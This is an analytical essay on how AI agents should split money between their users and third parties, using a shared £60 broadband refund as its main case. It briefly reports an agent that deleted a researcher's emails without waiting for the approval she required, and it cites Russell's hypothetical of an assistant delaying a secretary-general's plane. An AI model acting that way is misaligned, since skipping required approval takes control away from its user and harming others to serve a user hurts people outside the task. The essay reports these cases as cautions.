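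Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, an account of a workshop at Stanford in April 2025, gives the example of a man who asks his agent to find the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent recommends the one that suits him best, while a disloyal one may recommend whichever earns its provider the highest commission. Speakers at the workshop discussed three relationships a provider could have with its users. It could be a fiduciary, supply the agent as a mere tool and leave all the risk to the user, or accept limited duties under a contract.

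Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in *Designing Loyalty* that US law should impose a duty of loyalty on companies that develop agents or offer them to consumers, starting with fields such as finance and healthcare. The duty would cover only the task the user delegated. Among other things, a company would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence its agent and get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

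These proposals are mainly about conflicts between a user and the company behind her agent. A rule against booking a more expensive hotel to earn a commission doesn't determine whether the agent may keep money for her that her flatmate has a claim to.

An agent owes its user loyalty, so she has reason to complain if it gives away her money. A developer that trains its agents to be generous does so at its users' expense, and may even profit. For example, an agent that left large tips on its developer's own delivery service would seem kind to the drivers, but it would also be using the user's money to help its developer pay them.

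### The case for limits

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, objects that a perfectly loyal assistant could obey the law and still behave badly. In his example, which Aguirre and colleagues discuss, a man accidentally agrees to dinner with both his wife and a visiting secretary-general on his twentieth wedding anniversary. His assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane.

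Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's values, including her concern for other people. Users could choose how much weight the assistant gives to others' interests, above a required minimum. A more advanced assistant could learn this weight from its user's decisions, within hard ethical limits. Aguirre and colleagues accept that bad people would still use loyal assistants for bad ends.

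A weight of this kind is harder to apply to money than it sounds. Suppose the assistant multiplies the other person's share by a weight w, adds the user's share, and picks the division with the highest total. If w is below 1, every pound counts for more in the user's hands, so the assistant keeps everything. If w is above 1, it gives everything away. To get anything in between, each extra pound has to count for less when someone already has more. One standard way to do this is to use logarithms:

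V = ln(1 − p) + w × ln(p)

Here p is the share that goes to the other person, and V is highest when p = w / (1 + w). A weight of w = 1 produces an equal split. A weight of 0.4 gives the other person about 29%, close to what people give on average in dictator games. A required minimum weight of 0.25 would guarantee the other person at least 20%.

Whether a fifth is reasonable depends on whose money it is. It is too little for someone who owns half the money, and far too much for a stranger who emails to ask for some of the user's wages. The agent therefore has to work out who has a claim to the money before it can usefully apply a weight.

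A limit based on people's rights works better in both cases. The agent may pursue its user's interests, but it may not keep what belongs to someone else or deceive anyone to get more. It therefore has to give the flatmate his share, but it doesn't have to give the stranger anything.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, distinguishes between "principals" and everyone else. Principals are those Claude acts for and whose instructions it should give weight to. A user is a principal, but the flatmate who shares her bills isn't. Claude should still care about his wellbeing, and in a negotiation it should be honest and considerate towards the other side "without representing their interests".

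Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. They also hold Claude to a higher standard when it acts without instructions, just as a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked deserves more blame than one who does so on the client's orders. By this reasoning, an agent acting on its own initiative needs a good justification for giving away its user's money or for keeping someone else's.

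One suggested way to choose a response is to imagine that 1,000 different users had sent the same message and pick what works best for the group as a whole. This suits defaults because a default applies to everyone who gives no instructions. If 900 of 1,000 users with a shared refund would want to pay their flatmate half, paying half serves most of them, but the agent still needs a way to find out when a user is one of the other 100.

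OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the rules at the top, but context or a user's history can override the "guidelines" at the bottom. A default about generosity would fit among these guidelines. An agent could then learn from past payments that its user always gives her flatmate half, without being told. OpenAI also tells its models to ask questions where appropriate when an action depends on assumptions about what the user wants, and to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse.

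OpenAI has since updated the document. The main changes listed for August 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, not how to treat people outside the conversation.

Under both companies' rules, the other person can't give the agent orders. If the flatmate emails to demand £50, the agent learns what he wants but has no duty to pay. Anthropic's rules do give him some protection, since Claude should basically never lie to anyone it deals with. If a refund has arrived and he asks about it, Claude may decline to answer but shouldn't say it hasn't.

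These rules still leave developers plenty of choice. An agent could offer someone either £3 or £5 out of £10 and still be honest and considerate. Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended.

### A refund of £60

Suppose a broadband company refunds £60 to a user's account after a fault. The company's email says the refund is for her and her flatmate Sam, who share the bill. Her agent can read her email and make payments, but she has never told it what to do about refunds.

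The table shows what four defaults would do. The figures for the default that copies the user's past giving assume that she gives 28%, the average in dictator games. The last column shows how the British raters judged an LLM that divided £10 in about the same proportions.

| Default | User gets | Sam gets | Mean appropriateness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the user's share | £60 | £0 | -0.85 |
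| Split equally | £30 | £30 | 0.58 |
| Copy the user's past giving | £43 | £17 | -0.33 |
| Ask first | Her choice | Her choice | Not rated |

Unlike the recipient in the dictator game, Sam has an earlier claim to the money, so people would probably judge an agent even more harshly for sending him little or nothing.

Sam could object to the agent that maximises the user's share, because it keeps his money. He would be right by Anthropic's contractor standard. The user might object too, since she has to live with him and never asked for his half. An agent that considered her interests beyond this one payment might pay Sam just to avoid an argument.

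The agent should divide the refund in the same proportions as the bill, which it may be able to find in the user's bank records. Raters prefer an equal split, and most flatmates would probably expect one. But if the user pays £40 of every £60 bill, splitting a £60 refund equally with her flatmate costs her £10, and she could fairly object. Many models give half in dictator games whatever the details, so a developer should check that an agent doesn't also give half to a flatmate who paid nothing.

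Copying the user would match what people expect, since participants in He and colleagues' study assumed that an AI would choose much as they would. It also seems the most loyal option, but the result depends on which of her past decisions the agent copies. If it copies how she and Sam divided earlier refunds, it will probably get this one right. If it follows what she gives to strangers, Sam gets £17 and could reasonably object that his share of a refund isn't charity.

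An agent that keeps learning from its user's reactions may also drift towards giving almost nothing, as Hamman and colleagues' delegates did, even if the user would, on reflection, want it to give more. People often give less than they approve of, so an agent that copies their behaviour will do the same. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that an assistant could instead prompt its user to reflect when a request seems to go against the user's own moral standards.

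Asking the user first avoids guessing but takes up their time. Suppose an automatic equal split would be wrong for one user in ten, by £15 on average, which makes the expected error £1.50. Answering a question might take half a minute, worth 10p at £12 an hour, so the agent should ask. If the expected error on a £2 refund is 5p, the agent should split it without asking. Askell and colleagues similarly want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but not to check in more than necessary on simple tasks.

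The way an agent words its question may affect the user's answer, just as the form of the instructions affected honesty in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments. A user who wants to keep Sam's £30 has to refuse openly if the agent asks "Shall I send Sam his £30?", but she can say yes without thinking about Sam if it asks whether it should get the best result for her.

Asking has two other weaknesses. If the user never replies, the £60 stays in her account, so Sam gets no more than he would if the agent maximised her share. He may not know there was a refund. The agent also has to wait for the answer, which current agents don't always do. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a case from February 2026 in which a security researcher at Meta told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails from her inbox anyway.

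For this refund, the best default is probably to pay Sam his share of the bill and tell the user at once. If the agent can't work out his share, it should ask. A mistaken payment to a flatmate is fairly easy to correct, so the agent has less reason to ask than it would with a stranger.

### Where the games are a good guide

The refund resembles a dictator game because Sam can't reject his share to get a better one. A reward for finding a lost dog and a prize that two friends win together are similar cases. Nobody earned the money alone and both people have some claim to it, so an equal split is a sensible starting point.

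Selling a used sofa is more like an ultimatum game, because the buyer can walk away. The agent can reasonably try to get a good price, but if it demands too much, its user may get nothing. It may also have to turn down low offers. The American raters accepted such refusals from an LLM about as readily as from a person, so a developer needn't forbid them. But a user who would rather take £20 today than wait for £50 should be able to tell the agent, since a refusal costs her money.

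The games are little help when a shop charges £10 for a book, because there is no sum to divide. An agent that offered £12 to be nice would be wasting its user's money, and a loyal agent would look for a lower price.

They are also a poor guide to dividing money that the user earned. People don't expect a worker to give half her wages to anyone who asks. Without instructions, an agent should give away none of the user's earnings.

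Tips also come out of earned money, but custom sets the amount, usually as a percentage of the bill, and customs differ between countries. Copying the user's past behavior works better for tips than for the refund, because her past tips show what she wants in nearly the same situation and a waiter, unlike Sam, doesn't own a fixed share of the money.

Gifts to charity depend on what the user cares about and what she can afford, so the agent should ask her. Some of Hüholt and Szech's participants let an AI choose which of two charities would receive money, but not how much of their own money to give.

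### When generous offers help both sides

In the games so far, every pound for one person is a pound less for the other. In a trade, both people can gain because they value things differently. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. They took turns proposing trades, which the other two could accept or decline.

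Suppose a red chip is worth 10p to Ann and 40p to Ben, and a green one is worth 50p to Ann and 60p to Ben. If Ann offers three red chips for three green ones, Ben loses 60p by accepting. If she offers seven red for three green, Ben gains £1 and Ann still gains 80p. Ben should accept only the second offer, even though it looks too generous. In an earlier study of the same game, people tended to make cautious trades and one-for-one swaps, which limited what their groups earned.

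Everyone in Zhu and colleagues' experiment played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An "advisor" recommended a move, a "coach" commented on the player's plan, and a "delegate" made the move for the player. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

Groups with access to a delegate earned about 62% of the maximum possible, compared with 54% for groups in the earlier study, who had no AI. The advisor and the coach made little difference. The delegate's advantage is uncertain, since it wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .10) and the comparison group came from a different study.

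The delegates proposed larger and more lopsided trades than people did. When these trades went through, the people receiving the offers gained more than usual, while the players whose delegates made them gained slightly less per trade. In games where delegates were available, players who made their own offers each ended up with 21.8% of the group's maximum, compared with 20.1% for those who used a delegate and 17.9% for people in the earlier study. Players chose whether to delegate, so those who didn't may have been better traders to begin with, and the differences could also be chance. But the pattern suggests that some of the benefit of a generous agent goes to people who don't use one, and that its user needn't end up worse off.

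Most players still wanted to keep control. When Zhu and colleagues asked which kind of help they would choose in future, 44% picked the advisor and 19% the delegate. People sent the advisor's recommended offer unchanged only 71% of the time, and Zhu and colleagues think their edits removed some of the complex but valuable trades. So asking the user first may protect her from an agent that gives away too much, but it can also lead her to miss good deals that look bad at first.

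Zhu and colleagues suggest giving users a short period to veto an agent's action. A veto period would also suit the £60 refund. The agent could tell its user that it will send Sam his £30 tomorrow unless she objects, and if she never reads the message, Sam still gets his money.
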